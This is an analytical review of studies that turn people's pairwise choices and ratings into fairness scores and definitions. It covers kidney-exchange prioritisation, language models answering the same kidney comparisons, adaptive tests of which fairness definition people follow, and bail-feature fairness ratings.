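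The departures have only a modest effect on predicted choices. The direct scores imply that a healthy patient beats one with cancer 81 percent of the time if both are young light drinkers, and 74 percent of the time if both are young heavy drinkers. The attribute-based model predicts 77 percent in both cases. For these eight patients, it predicts nearly the same choices with three parameters as the direct scores do with seven.

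The saving becomes important with more attributes. Ten attributes with two values each would make 1,024 kinds of patient and 523,776 pairs, far too many to score directly, while the attribute-based model would need only ten numbers. It could also score combinations that nobody had compared. But this assumes that the effects don't depend on each other. The researchers could test that assumption here only because they had asked about every combination.

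The survey also doesn't show how to score values between the ones it tested. For example, it covered only two ages, 30 and 70. If every year of age has the same effect on utility, a 50-year-old's multiplier is the square root of 0.089, about 0.30. But respondents might see little difference between 30 and 50 and a large one between 50 and 70, and their answers fit both possibilities equally well. Freedman and colleagues agree that a real exchange would need more than two values for attributes such as age.

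The formula in the software manual also has an error term, which lets each kind of patient be more or less popular than their attributes predict. Its spread indicates how much the attributes leave unexplained. In an example from BradleyTerry2, body length predicts which of two lizards wins a fight, and the error has a standard deviation of 1.13. A lizard whose utility is higher than its opponent's by that amount would win three times in four, so length alone explains little. Freedman and colleagues included an error term but did not report its spread. The attribute-based scores leave it out, since they are exact products of the multipliers.

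### Using the scores to break ties

A kidney exchange program searches for loops of patients and donors, in which each donor gives a kidney to the next patient in the loop. Exchanges usually limit a loop to between two and four patients, because surgeons must operate on everyone in it at the same time. Otherwise a donor could back out once their own patient had received a kidney. Some exchanges also use chains, which start with a donor who gives a kidney without needing one for someone else. The program picks a set of loops and chains in which nobody appears twice.

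In the version by Freedman and colleagues, the program runs twice. The first run counts every transplant as 1 and finds the largest possible number of transplants, Q. The second run looks for the arrangement with the highest

Σ w(v), summed over the patients v who receive a kidney,

on condition that at least Q patients receive one. Here w(v) is the direct score for that kind of patient.

Suppose a patient with blood type A has a donor with type B, while two patients with type B each have a donor with type A. The type A patient can swap donors with either of the others, but not both. Each option means two transplants, so the choice between them depends on the patients' scores.

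The researchers tested this in a simulated exchange modelled on the US one. New patients and donors arrived every day, the program matched some of them, and half of the matches fell through, as many real ones do for medical or practical reasons. They ran 20 five-year simulations in which the program used the scores to break ties, and 20 in which it broke ties arbitrarily.

Both versions matched about 62 percent of patients overall. The totals could have differed even though both versions maximise the number of transplants each day, because today's choice of patients affects who is left to match tomorrow. Without scores, every kind of patient had about the same chance of a match, but with them the program matched healthy young light drinkers nearly twice as often as old heavy drinkers with cancer. The scores are used only to break ties, but ties come up often enough for this to have a large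 effect over five years.

The effect fell almost entirely on patients with an unfavourable combination of blood types. A patient with type O can receive a kidney only from a type O donor, and a donor with type AB can give only to a type AB patient, so anyone who has type O, or whose donor has type AB, is hard to match. The scores substantially changed which of these patients got a match. Other patients usually found a match anyway, so they fared about the same with or without the scores. A low score therefore mainly hurts people who already have trouble finding a kidney. Freedman and colleagues expect this result to hold for other scores and for real exchanges, but take no position on whether it counts for or against setting priorities this way.

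In a final experiment, they replaced the scores with equally spaced weights in the same order, from 1 for the top patient down to 0.993 for the bottom one. The program matched each kind of patient about as often as before. Weights that differ by less than one percent can still affect who is matched. The number of transplants is fixed at Q, so adding the same amount to every weight raises the total for every arrangement equally. Only the relative sizes of the gaps between weights matter, so weights from 0.993 to 1 lead to exactly the same decisions as weights from 0 to 7.

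The spacing between scores can still matter in individual cases. Suppose one arrangement would help the top-ranked and bottom-ranked patients, and another would help those ranked second and third. The direct scores favour the first arrangement, by 1.003 to 0.340, but evenly spaced scores from 0 to 7 favour the second, by 11 to 7. Such conflicts were evidently too rare in the simulations, or too evenly balanced, to change the overall results.

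The win totals determine the ranking, and the ranking drove the results, so an exchange that only counted wins would have matched much the same patients. The Bradley-Terry model would have been more useful if each respondent had answered only some of the questions. Raw win rates would then have depended partly on which opponents each patient faced, and the model corrects for that.

### What a ratio of scores means

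The top patient's score is 4.2 times that of an otherwise identical patient with cancer, so the odds of a randomly chosen respondent picking the healthy patient are 4.2 to 1. These odds depend on the noise scale as well as on people's values. Halving the noise would square the ratio, to about 18, even if people valued saving each patient as much as before.

Treating the ratio between scores as moral importance would have serious consequences if the program did not fix the number of transplants first. Suppose it maximised the total score instead. Four young light drinkers with cancer have a combined score of 4 × 0.236 = 0.94, while one healthy young light drinker scores 1, so the program would give one kidney to the healthy patient rather than four kidneys to the other group. The top score is about 360 times the bottom one, so one patient with the top score would outweigh hundreds with the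 bottom score. Adding the scores is a step the program introduces, as the Bradley-Terry model uses them only to give the odds of one patient being chosen over another. Using the scores only to break ties avoids the worst of these results, and the experiment with equally spaced scores suggests that the remaining effect of the ratios is small.

### The same comparisons put to language models

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave the 28 comparisons to nine language models and compared their answers with those of the 289 people. Each model answered the full set 30 times, in random order, with its earlier answers still in its context. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the findings may not apply to current ones.

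All nine models ranked the same two patients at the top and the same two at the bottom as people did. They differed on the middle four, whose order depends on how youth is weighed against light drinking. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the same order as people. Two DeepSeek models ranked every 30-year-old above every 70-year-old. The other five gave more weight to drinking than to age, and two of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3, ranked every light drinker above every heavy drinker.

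Dickerson and colleagues compare these strict orders to the way a dictionary sorts words, where later letters matter only if the earlier ones are the same. They contrast this with people, who let two smaller drawbacks outweigh a larger one. A weighted sum can describe both patterns. In the fit to people's answers, the weight on age is smaller than the weights on drinking and cancer combined, but it would have to be larger to reproduce the DeepSeek ranking.

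The rankings depended on how the researchers queried the models. When the researchers hid the models' earlier answers, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku switched from putting drinking first to strictly putting age first. Gemini 1.5 Pro's ranking stopped matching people's when the researchers changed its temperature, which controls how random its output is. At the highest temperature its choices were nearly random, with win rates between 46 and 53 percent.

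Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking also depended on how its choices were counted. Its win rates put the patients in the same order as people's did. The researchers also applied the Kemeny-Young rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest choices, and this put all the younger patients above all the older ones. Agreement that depends on the counting rule is weak evidence that a model weighs the attributes as people do.

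Win rates have an advantage over Bradley-Terry scores here because they are always finite. For eight of the nine models, the top patient's win rate rounds to 100 percent, compared with 94 percent for people. If a patient never loses, raising their score always makes the answers more probable, so maximum likelihood gives no finite score. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* gives the general condition for finite scores: however we divide the options into two groups, each group must contain an option that has beaten one from the other group. BradleyTerry2 offers a modified fit that always returns finite scores. But if the top patient never lost, the size of their lead would depend on the modification and on how many times the researchers repeated the questions.

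## Finding which definition of fairness a person follows

Srivastava and colleagues wanted to know which of four mathematical definitions of fairness each participant was following, because anyone who builds a predictive algorithm has to choose among such definitions. Computer scientists have proposed many and have proved that an algorithm can't in general satisfy all of them at once.

### Ten people and two algorithms

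Each question showed ten invented people, who were criminal defendants in one version of the study and patients at risk of skin cancer in the other. Participants could see each person's race, gender and actual outcome (for example, whether they reoffended), along with two algorithms' predictions. They chose the algorithm they considered more discriminatory and explained why in a text box. The group always consisted of three white men, two white women, two Black men and three Black women, according to Dasch, Rice and colleagues in *Opportunities for a More Interdisciplinary Approach to Perceptions of Fairness*.

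The two algorithms in a question always had the same overall accuracy, so that participants wouldn't object to one just for being less accurate. Each scenario had 100 participants, who each received $5 for answering at most 20 questions. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. For crime, they expected most people to want equal rates of false negatives or false positives, because of press coverage of possible racial bias in COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. For cancer, they expected most people to want equal accuracy, because medical research has relied heavily on white men.

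### The four definitions

Suppose two of the five white defendants and three of the five Black defendants go on to reoffend. Algorithm 1 correctly flags one white defendant as a future reoffender, and flags three Black defendants, of whom two reoffend. Algorithm 2 flags two white defendants, of whom one reoffends, and two Black defendants, who both reoffend. Each algorithm makes three mistakes.

The definitions, which I'll call rules, each require a different rate to be the same in every group:

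- Demographic parity uses the share of the group that the algorithm flags.
- Error parity uses the share of the group for whom the prediction is wrong.
- False discovery parity uses the share of flagged people who don't reoffend.
- False negative parity uses the share of reoffenders whom the algorithm fails to flag.

| Rule | Algorithm 1, Black / white | Algorithm 2, Black / white |
|---|---|---|
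| Demographic parity | 3/5 / 1/5 | 2/5 / 2/5 |
| Error parity | 2/5 / 1/5 | 1/5 / 2/5 |
| False discovery parity | 1/3 / 0/1 | 0/2 / 1/2 |
| False negative parity | 1/3 / 1/2 | 1/3 / 1/2 |

Algorithm 1 breaks all four rules. Algorithm 2 breaks every rule except demographic parity.

Demographic parity is the only one of the four definitions that doesn't depend on whether defendants actually reoffended. An algorithm that flagged every reoffender and nobody else would satisfy the other three but violate demographic parity, because Black defendants in this example reoffend at a higher rate. One participant encountered this problem and asked afterwards, "is it discriminatory to predict correctly?"

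### From rates to a predicted answer

A rule alone doesn't give the probability of an answer. Srivastava and colleagues first needed a number for how badly an algorithm breaks a rule. They used the generalized entropy index, which economists use to measure income inequality and which Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, had applied to algorithms. For N groups with rates b_1 to b_N and an average rate of μ, the index is

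E = (1 / 2N) × Σ [(b_G / μ)² − 1].

Under demographic parity, algorithm 1 has rates of 0.6 and 0.2, which average 0.4. Dividing by the average gives 1.5 and 0.5, and squaring gives 2.25 and 0.25. Subtracting 1 from each leaves 1.25 and −0.75, which add up to 0.5. Dividing by 2N, which is 4, gives an index of 0.125. Algorithm 2 has equal rates, so its index is 0.

The logistic function then converts the difference between the two indices into a probability. A follower of demographic parity calls algorithm 1 more discriminatory with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−0.125)), or 0.53. This is barely above chance, even though algorithm 1 flags Black defendants three times as often as white ones and algorithm 2 flags both groups equally often.

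The index depends only on the ratio between the rates, so rates of 6 and 2 percent give the same 0.125 as 60 and 20 percent. Its value therefore depends on which outcome the researchers count. If they counted the people algorithm 1 does not flag, the rates would be 40 and 80 percent and the index would fall to 0.056, although the predictions are the same. For error parity, Srivastava and colleagues count mistakes, which gives algorithm 1 an index of 0.056. Speicher and colleagues count correct predictions, which would give 0.010.

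The predictions also depend on how the researchers divide people into groups. With two groups, the index can't exceed 0.5, so even the most unequal algorithm has a predicted probability of only 0.62 against a perfectly equal one. With four groups, the maximum index is 1.5 and the probability rises to 0.82. One participant explained their answer by saying, "It expected only black females to reoffend." An algorithm like that has an index of 1.5 if the groups are the four combinations of race and gender, but 0.5 if the groups are the two races or the two genders. Srivastava and colleagues define the index over "groups" without specifying which of these they used.

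The logistic function has a fixed noise scale of 1. In a footnote, Srivastava and colleagues call their response model "one reasonable choice" among many. A noise scale of 0.1 would raise the 0.53 probability to 0.78. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010), the source of their method for choosing questions, uses the same formula for simulated people choosing between lotteries with payoffs of up to ten dollars. A difference of two dollars in expected value gives a 0.88 probability of choosing the better lottery. The inequality index never gets near 2, so the same noise scale implies that people judge fairness far more erratically than they choose lotteries. Srivastava and colleagues had no evidence for this, and they didn't estimate the noise scale from the answers.

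### Learning from one answer

The program begins by giving each rule a probability of 1/4. After each answer, it updates these probabilities using Bayes' theorem. It multiplies each rule's probability by the probability that a follower of the rule would have given that answer, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

In the example, the algorithms differ only on demographic parity. Error parity gives both an index of 0.056, false discovery parity gives both 0.5 and false negative parity gives both 0.02, so followers of these rules would split evenly. If a participant calls algorithm 1 more discriminatory, the new probability of demographic parity is

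(0.25 × 0.531) / (0.25 × 0.531 + 3 × 0.25 × 0.5) = 0.262.

The other three rules drop to 0.246 each. A participant counted as matching a rule when that rule's probability exceeded 80 percent. It would take 42 answers like this one in a row to pass that threshold.

A better question requires far fewer answers. Suppose one algorithm flags only Black women, the other flags every group at the same rate, and followers of the three rules other than demographic parity would still split evenly between them. With four groups, one answer favouring the equal-rate algorithm raises the probability that the person follows demographic parity from 25 to 35 percent, and six in a row raise it past 80 percent. With two groups, it takes twelve in a row to pass 80 percent.

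### Choosing the next question

The researchers chose from 9,262 possible questions, which they call tests, using EC2 ("equivalence class edge cutting"), an algorithm by Golovin and colleagues. Each possible list of answers to all 9,262 tests would make one of the four rules the most probable, so the lists fall into four classes. EC2 connects every pair of lists from different classes with an edge, which has more weight if the two lists are more probable. When the participant answers a test, the program discards every list with the opposite answer, along with its edges. EC2 picks the test that would remove the most weight on average. Once no edges are left, all the remaining lists favour the same rule.

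There are 2^9262 lists, far too many for any computer, so Srivastava and colleagues used an approximation that needs only the current probabilities of the four rules. It adds up the squares of the four probabilities. The sum is 0.25 when the rules are equally probable and 1 when one of them is certain. For each test, the program calculates what the sum would be after each possible answer and averages the two results, weighted by the probability of each answer. It then picks the test with the highest average. The example with algorithms 1 and 2 would raise the sum from 0.25 to only about 0.2502. The test with the algorithm that flags only Black women would raise it to 0.269 with four groups, a gain about a hundred times as large.

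Simpler methods can fail badly when answers are noisy. Uncertainty sampling, for example, picks the test whose answer is hardest to predict. But if the followers of each of the four rules would split evenly on a test, its answer is as hard to predict as possible and carries no information about which rule a person follows. In simulations by Golovin and colleagues, uncertainty sampling did worse than picking tests at random, while the approximation to EC2 did best. The approximation lost this advantage when the competing theories had uncertain parameter values. Srivastava and colleagues avoided that difficulty by fixing the noise scale.

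To see how much time the method saves, the researchers simulated one participant for each rule, who answered with exactly the probabilities in the response model. It took about 20 answers for one rule to reach a high probability with adaptive tests, compared with at least 600 with random tests. This shows that the method is efficient if people behave as the model assumes, but the simulation doesn't test whether they do.

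The speed reported for the simulation is easier to explain if the index used the four combinations of race and gender rather than two groups. With two groups, a simulated participant would need about 20 tests on average to pass 80 percent, even if every test were as informative as the model allows, with a probability of 0.62 for one answer under the correct rule and 0.38 under the other three. Real tests rarely separate the rules that well. A lucky run for each rule could also explain the speed.

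### What the participants chose

Demographic parity won easily in both scenarios. The table shows the percentage of participants who matched each rule.

| Scenario | Demographic parity | Error parity | False discovery parity | False negative parity | No match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 80% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 14% |
| Skin cancer | 73% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

Both hypotheses about which rule people would prefer were therefore wrong. Careless clicking doesn't explain the result, because the program did not tend to pick demographic parity for simulated participants who answered at random. Participants' written explanations also give the result some support. One participant who matched demographic parity wrote about predictions without mentioning true outcomes, while another who matched none of the definitions wrote about false negatives at one point and accuracy at another.

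In the crime scenario, the share of people who matched demographic parity was between 72 and 82 percent in every demographic group the researchers checked. The largest gap was between white participants, at 82 percent, and everyone else, at 72 percent. Only about a third of the sample was not white, so the gap has a standard error of around nine points, and the data are consistent with either no difference or a substantial one.

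A smaller experiment tested whether people chose demographic parity only because the other rules are hard to work out. Twenty people per scenario used a version with drop-down menus that displayed the relevant rates for each algorithm. Demographic parity matched the choices of 17 of the 20 people in the crime scenario but only 9 of the 20 in the cancer scenario. Srivastava and colleagues describe both results as a majority and conclude that their finding holds when participants don't have to calculate the rates. But 9 out of 20 is less than half, and chance alone would rarely produce so large a drop from the 73 percent in the larger experiment. Displaying the rates may well have changed what people chose in the cancer scenario.

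### Other explanations

A high probability means only that a rule explains the answers better than the other three do, so the rule may still explain them poorly. If all 20 tests had four groups and were like the one with the algorithm that flags only Black women, someone who went against demographic parity in four of them would still match it with a probability of 94 percent. The published tables don't show how many of each person's answers the winning rule predicted.

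The researchers repeated the study without demographic parity, using the drop-down version and 50 people per scenario. They added false positive parity, which uses the share of non-reoffenders whom the algorithm flags, and false omission parity, which uses the share of unflagged people who reoffend. About half of the participants matched none of the definitions, which Srivastava and colleagues take as support for their original result. In the crime scenario, however, 32 percent matched false positive parity and 18 percent matched false negative parity, whereas only 6 percent had matched anything other than demographic parity in the first study. If the two groups of participants were similar, many people in the second study would have matched demographic parity had it been included, but instead matched a different rule with more than 80 percent probability.

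False positive parity was never tested against demographic parity. This is a serious gap, because an algorithm that flags more people in one group will often wrongly flag more of them too, so both rules will often lead to the same choice. Someone in the first experiment who cared about innocent people being flagged could easily have been classified as following demographic parity. The researchers mentioned false positives in their hypothesis about crime, but the first experiment could not detect a preference for equal false positive rates.

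The design also can't distinguish demographic parity from an even simpler rule. *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders* (2024) includes quantitative parity in its survey, defining it as an equal number of positive predictions for each group, whatever the groups' sizes. Srivastava's ten people were five white and five Black, and also five men and five women. Because the groups were the same size, equal numbers were also equal shares, so participants may just have counted how many people in each group were flagged.

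Counting is also much less work than applying the other rules, which require comparing each prediction with the true outcome. Dasch and colleagues describe a study by Saha and colleagues (2020) in which people found demographic parity easier to understand than rules based on false negatives. People also tended to like a rule less the better they understood it. If that holds here, a participant who chose by demographic parity because it was easy might have rejected it after more thought.

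The two algorithms were always equally accurate, so participants never had to give up accuracy to get parity. A separate survey in the same paper offered that trade-off. One algorithm was 94 percent accurate overall, with 89 percent for women and 99 percent for men. Another was 86 percent accurate for both groups. More people chose the more accurate algorithm when the predictions affected cancer treatment or prison sentences than when they affected flu care or bail. This fits the researchers' third hypothesis, but the equal algorithm was less accurate for women as well as for men, so even someone who cares a great deal about equality could reject it.

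### Later studies

Studies that asked different questions have found that people prefer other definitions. Dasch and colleagues review one by Harrison and colleagues (2020), in which 502 people chose between models for bail decisions. Participants slightly preferred equal false positive rates to equal accuracy. The wording may have caused this preference, because the graphs labelled the false positive rate "Mistakenly Denied Bail", which describes a concrete harm, and the other measure "Accuracy", which describes an abstract good.

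*Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (Yokota and Nakao, 2025) is the closest match to Srivastava's design. Yokota and Nakao showed 837 people ten job applicants, the true hiring results and the predictions of two models, and had them choose between the models twenty times. Unlike Srivastava, they asked which model was better and fitted weights on seven measures for each person instead of picking one rule. They then sorted people into five clusters. The two largest, with 89 percent of participants, showed no particular preference on any fairness measure. Only one cluster, with 22 people, prioritized disparate impact, which is the share of Black applicants predicted to be hired divided by the same share for white applicants.

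The change of question could explain much of the apparent contradiction with the earlier result, since someone can think that a model is discriminatory and still think it is better overall. A wish for equality is also hard to detect with the model that Yokota and Nakao fitted. It multiplies disparate impact by a single weight, which only suits people who always want the ratio to be higher or always want it to be lower. A person who wants equality prefers a ratio of 1 to both 0.5 and 2, which no single weight can express. Srivastava's index avoids this problem because it treats inequality in either direction alike. Estimating seven overlapping weights from twenty answers is also difficult, so the 89 percent is weak evidence that people don't care about fairness.

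Telukunta and colleagues used ratings instead of choices. They asked 75 people to rate the fairness of a program that predicts whether a donated kidney will be accepted for a patient, and fitted one set of weights on six fairness measures to everyone's answers. Equal accuracy got the largest weight, between 0.38 and 0.48 depending on whether the groups were defined by age, gender or race. Demographic parity, which they call statistical parity, got between 0.15 and 0.28. But everyone rated the same program, and it was close to equal on several of the six measures, so if someone called it fair, it's hard to tell which of those measures they had in mind. The fitting method also failed to converge properly in simulations when it started from equal weights, which is another reason to be cautious about the exact numbers.

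Other researchers have used findings of this kind to choose their measures. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) evaluates decisions by demographic parity, partly on the grounds that it captures lay people's perception of fairness better than competing measures. This claim is stronger than the evidence from Srivastava's experiment supports.

### Building a definition from people's answers

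Two of the three researchers later tried to avoid relying on a fixed list. In *A Human-in-the-loop Framework to Construct Context-aware Mathematical Notions of Outcome Fairness*, Yaghini, Krause and Heidari (2021) build a definition for each participant from three ingredients. Circumstances are facts that should not affect how well someone fares, desert is how good an outcome the person deserves, and utility is how much the decision helps or harms them. A decision process is fair if people with the same desert have the same chances of each level of utility, whatever their circumstances.

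Many familiar fairness rules are special cases of this definition. Suppose circumstances mean race and utility means the prediction a person receives. If everyone is equally deserving, the definition becomes demographic parity. If desert depends only on whether the person reoffends, it becomes equalized odds, which requires equal false positive and false negative rates across races. Choosing between the two rules means deciding whether reoffending justifies a different prediction, and participants in the framework answer questions like this directly.

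Each participant answered 55 questions about invented defendants. Some asked whether a feature, such as age, could justify unequal outcomes. Others showed two defendants and asked which one deserved more lenient treatment, or which one benefited more from the algorithm's decision. Yaghini and colleagues assumed that desert is a weighted sum of a defendant's features and true outcome, as in the attribute-based kidney scores, and that the noise is normal, as in Thurstone's model. The probability of choosing defendant 1 as more deserving is then

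Φ(δ · (x_1 − x_2)),

where x_1 and x_2 list the facts about each defendant, δ lists the participant's weights, and Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given value. They estimated utility in the same way, with the algorithm's prediction added to the list of facts.

They also required the squares of the weights to add up to at most 1. If two defendants differ by one unit on a single feature, the predicted probability can't exceed Φ(1), or 84 percent, unless the participant reports high confidence, which counts as doubling the difference. The noise scale is again an assumption, but here it affects how strong the estimated preferences are, not which of four rules is selected.

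Participants in this small study wanted to consider race, gender, age and criminal history as well as the true and predicted outcomes. The four rules in the 2019 experiment could not represent this view, because they use race and gender only to define the groups and leave out age and criminal history. The new framework can, but it will also reproduce a participant's belief that one race deserves more leniency than another. Yaghini and colleagues say they used crowdsourcing only to show that the method is feasible, and that they don't consider the average opinion of ordinary people a sound way to settle moral dilemmas.

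## Predicting fairness judgments from ratings

Srivastava's participants judged an algorithm's predictions, while Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked people about the information used to make such predictions. Their example was COMPAS, which courts in Broward County, Florida, use to help decide which defendants to release before trial. COMPAS draws on a long questionnaire, with questions such as how many of the defendant's friends have ever been arrested.

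The researchers took ten kinds of information from the questionnaire and surveyed 576 Americans in autumn 2017. Of these, 196 were experienced Mechanical Turk workers and 380 came from a survey company's panel that roughly matched the census. For each kind of information, respondents rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that it is fair to use it in deciding on bail. These are the Mechanical Turk workers' answers:

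| Kind of information | Mean rating | Unfair (1–3) | Neutral (4) | Fair (5–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 6.38 | 3% | 3% | 95% |
| Own criminal history | 6.37 | 3% | 3% | 94% |
| Substance abuse | 4.84 | 24% | 7% | 68% |
| Stability of job and housing | 4.49 | 29% | 9% | 62% |
| Personality | 3.87 | 44% | 10% | 46% |
| Attitudes to crime | 3.63 | 51% | 9% | 40% |
| Neighbourhood safety | 3.14 | 64% | 7% | 30% |
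| Criminal history of family and friends | 2.78 | 67% | 7% | 26% |
| Social life and free time | 2.70 | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Education and school behaviour | 2.70 | 71% | 8% | 21% |

Most respondents rejected five of the ten, although none of the ten is race, gender or another characteristic that discrimination law protects.

### One score and a fixed threshold

To explain these judgments, the researchers proposed eight properties, drawn from law and philosophy, that might make information fair or unfair to use. Courts, for example, admit only relevant evidence, and some philosophers hold that people should answer for their choices but not for their bad luck. In a preliminary survey, respondents picked reasons for their fairness ratings from a list of the eight. They cited relevance in 74 percent of answers and wrote in their own reason in fewer than 3 percent. These results support the list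 less than they seem to, because people tend to choose from the options they are given.

In the main survey, each respondent rated every kind of information on all eight properties, again from 1 to 7. The researchers then reduced the fairness ratings to two answers, counting 1 to 3 as "unfair" and 4 to 7 as "fair", and fitted a logistic regression:

P(fair) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w_1r_1 + … + w_8r_8 − t))).

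Here r_1 to r_8 are one person's property ratings, w_1 to w_8 are the weights and t is a threshold. The model predicts "fair" when the weighted sum is above t. The pairwise formula has the same form, with u_A − u_B in place of the weighted sum minus t, so it compares two scores instead of comparing one score with a threshold that is the same for everybody. Adding a positive constant to every utility doesn't change the pairwise predictions, because the constant cancels out, but adding it to every weighted sum makes the rating model predict "fair" more often.

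The next table gives the weights as odds ratios, which show how much one extra point on a property multiplies the odds of a "fair" answer. The weights come from a version of the model that is fitted to both samples and allows for differences in how lenient respondents are overall.

| Property | What respondents rated | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | It is relevant to this decision | 2.47 |
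| Causes outcome | It can cause the person to breach bail | 1.29 |
| Reliability | Courts can assess it reliably | 1.27 |
| Volition | A person can change it by choice | 1.18 |
| Caused by group membership | Belonging to a legally protected group can cause it | 1.03 (no clear effect) |
| Privacy | It is private | 0.95 |
| Causes disparity | Using it can harm legally protected groups | 0.95 (no clear effect) |
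| Vicious cycle | Using it can cause a vicious cycle | 0.84 |

Relevance has by far the largest effect on fairness judgments. If someone has an even chance of calling a kind of information fair, one more point for relevance raises the chance to 71 percent. Moving the other five properties with clear effects one point each in the favourable direction has a slightly smaller effect in total.

### How good is 88 percent?

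The model correctly predicted 88 percent of the Mechanical Turk workers' judgments and 87 percent of the panel's. Of the workers' 1,960 ratings, 1,125 were 4 or higher, so a program that always answered "fair" would have scored 57 percent. A tougher baseline gives the majority's answer for each kind of information, such as "fair" for current charges and "unfair" for education. Based on the first table, it would score about 72 percent without using any information about the individual respondent. The property ratings therefore improve accuracy by about 16 percentage points over this baseline.

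About half the errors came from ratings of 3 and 4, although these made up only 17 percent of all ratings. The model misclassified 36 percent of the 3s and 33 percent of the 4s, but only 1 percent of the 7s. This is partly because the cut-off puts two people who barely differ into opposite categories. Leaving out neutral ratings raised accuracy to 90.5 percent.

The same model correctly predicted at least eight out of ten judgments for more than 85 percent of the Mechanical Turk workers. If every judgment had the same 11 percent chance of error, we would expect about 91 percent of workers to reach that mark. The model could therefore fit a small group of workers badly, but not a large one.

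It isn't clear whether the model was tested on new people. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues say they split the data randomly in half, but they don't mention keeping each person's ten judgments together. If they split individual judgments, almost every respondent would have had some in both halves. The breakdown of errors also covers the whole data set, including the half used for fitting. The model had only nine numbers to fit, so it couldn't have memorised much about individuals, and its accuracy on new people is probably close to the reported figure. But both halves concerned the same ten kinds of information, so the test gives little evidence of how well the model would predict judgments about other kinds.

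A later replication fills most of this gap. Albach (2021), in *The Role of Accuracy in Algorithmic Process Fairness Across Multiple Domains*, repeated the survey for bail and five other areas: child protection, hospital care, insurance, loans and unemployment aid. Each participant saw only one area, so testing a model in a different area meant using new people and mostly new kinds of information. Models fitted in other areas predicted 81.4 percent of the bail judgments on average, only 1.2 percentage points less than a model fitted to bail (82.6 percent). Both figures are lower than the original 90.5 percent, which Albach attributes to noisier data.

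### Do people disagree about facts or about fairness?

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues infer that people reason alike about fairness and disagree mainly about the properties. Lecture slides by Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues, *Understanding and Accounting for Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, present this as disagreement over the inputs and agreement on how they lead to a verdict. This conclusion is hopeful because better data might then settle many disputes. For example, if people disagree about using friends' arrests only because they disagree about whether having such friends makes a defendant more likely to breach bail, researchers could test whether it does.

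Most of the predictive power comes from relevance, which isn't a purely factual property. Two people can agree on how well friends' arrests predict a breach of bail and still disagree about whether a court should treat them as relevant. Albach found that relevance alone often predicted fairness judgments as well as all eight properties together, and suspected that some respondents read "relevant" as another word for "fair". A new survey of 585 people therefore replaced relevance with a more specific statement, that using the information would make decisions more accurate. The full model's accuracy fell in five of the six areas, which supports the suspicion. But the new property alone still usually predicted better than any combination of the other seven, so beliefs about accuracy, which data could correct, do seem to matter.

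Respondents disagreed most about whether information harms protected groups and whether it results from belonging to one. Those are the two properties with no clear effect on fairness judgments, so they can't explain much of the dispute over fairness.

The same person supplies both the property ratings and the verdict, so the verdict may also influence the ratings. Someone who is appalled that a court would consider information about a defendant's friends may therefore rate that information irrelevant and unreliable. The model would then be predicting a verdict from ratings that the verdict produced. In *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, Liu, Wojcik and Ditto argue that people often shape their factual beliefs to fit their moral intuitions.

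Grgić-Hlača and colleagues tried to check for this with a separate survey that asked about the properties but never mentioned fairness. They compared its answers with the main survey's using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. The divergence was below 0.1 for 90 percent of the questions and below 0.14 for the rest. They concluded that asking about fairness hardly affects the property ratings, but I don't find this very reassuring.

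A divergence of 0.1 can correspond to a shift from an even split between two answers to about 70–30. People can also form a verdict without being asked, so the check measures the effect of asking for a verdict rather than of having one.

An earlier experiment by Grgić-Hlača's group, which Albach describes, gives better evidence that beliefs influence verdicts. People judged it fairer to use a piece of information when the researchers presented it as making decisions more accurate. Because the researchers supplied that belief, the respondents' verdicts can't have produced it.

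The study's own results also pose a difficulty for the claim that people reason alike. Among respondents who gave the same property ratings, the odds of a "fair" answer were 1.54 times as high in the panel as among the Mechanical Turk workers. If a Mechanical Turk worker had a 50 percent chance of saying "fair", a panel member with the same ratings had a 61 percent chance. *Explaining Models* (2019), which collected people's own explanations of their fairness judgments, also reports comments consistent with individuals weighing such properties differently.

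The success of a single model also doesn't prove that people share its weights. Someone who cares only about relevance and someone who cares only about reliability will give the same verdicts whenever the two ratings rise and fall together. Fitting separate weights for each person would test whether people share them, but ten judgments per person are too few to estimate eight weights.

### Ratings compared with choices

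A respondent who thinks courts should ignore both a defendant's social life and their schooling can rate both 1. A pairwise question would make them name one as fairer to use, and their answer would not show that they rejected both. Designers of a bail program must decide whether to include each kind of information, so ratings suit that decision better than comparisons do. Comparisons are better suited to allocating kidneys, where one patient has to come first.

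The lecture slides by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues show how ratings could guide such a design. They measure a program's fairness as the share of people who accept every kind of information it uses, which cannot be calculated from pairwise choices. They then look for an accurate program with a high share. Among the Mechanical Turk workers, a program that used education could score at most 29 percent, even with neutral ratings counted as acceptance.

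On the other hand, ratings don't require respondents to make trade-offs. Respondents can call all ten kinds of information unfair without having to accept the less accurate predictions that would result from removing them. People also use rating scales differently, so the model can record disagreements that don't exist. In a pairwise comparison, a person's general leniency raises both options equally and cancels out.

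In *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues (2022) asked 329 Americans to rate eight facts about defendants, this time including age, gender and race. The average rating rose by 0.24 points with each step from very liberal to very conservative on a five-level scale, or about one point from end to end. Yet all the political groups ranked the eight facts in almost the same order, so researchers using a pairwise survey could easily have concluded that liberals and conservatives agree.

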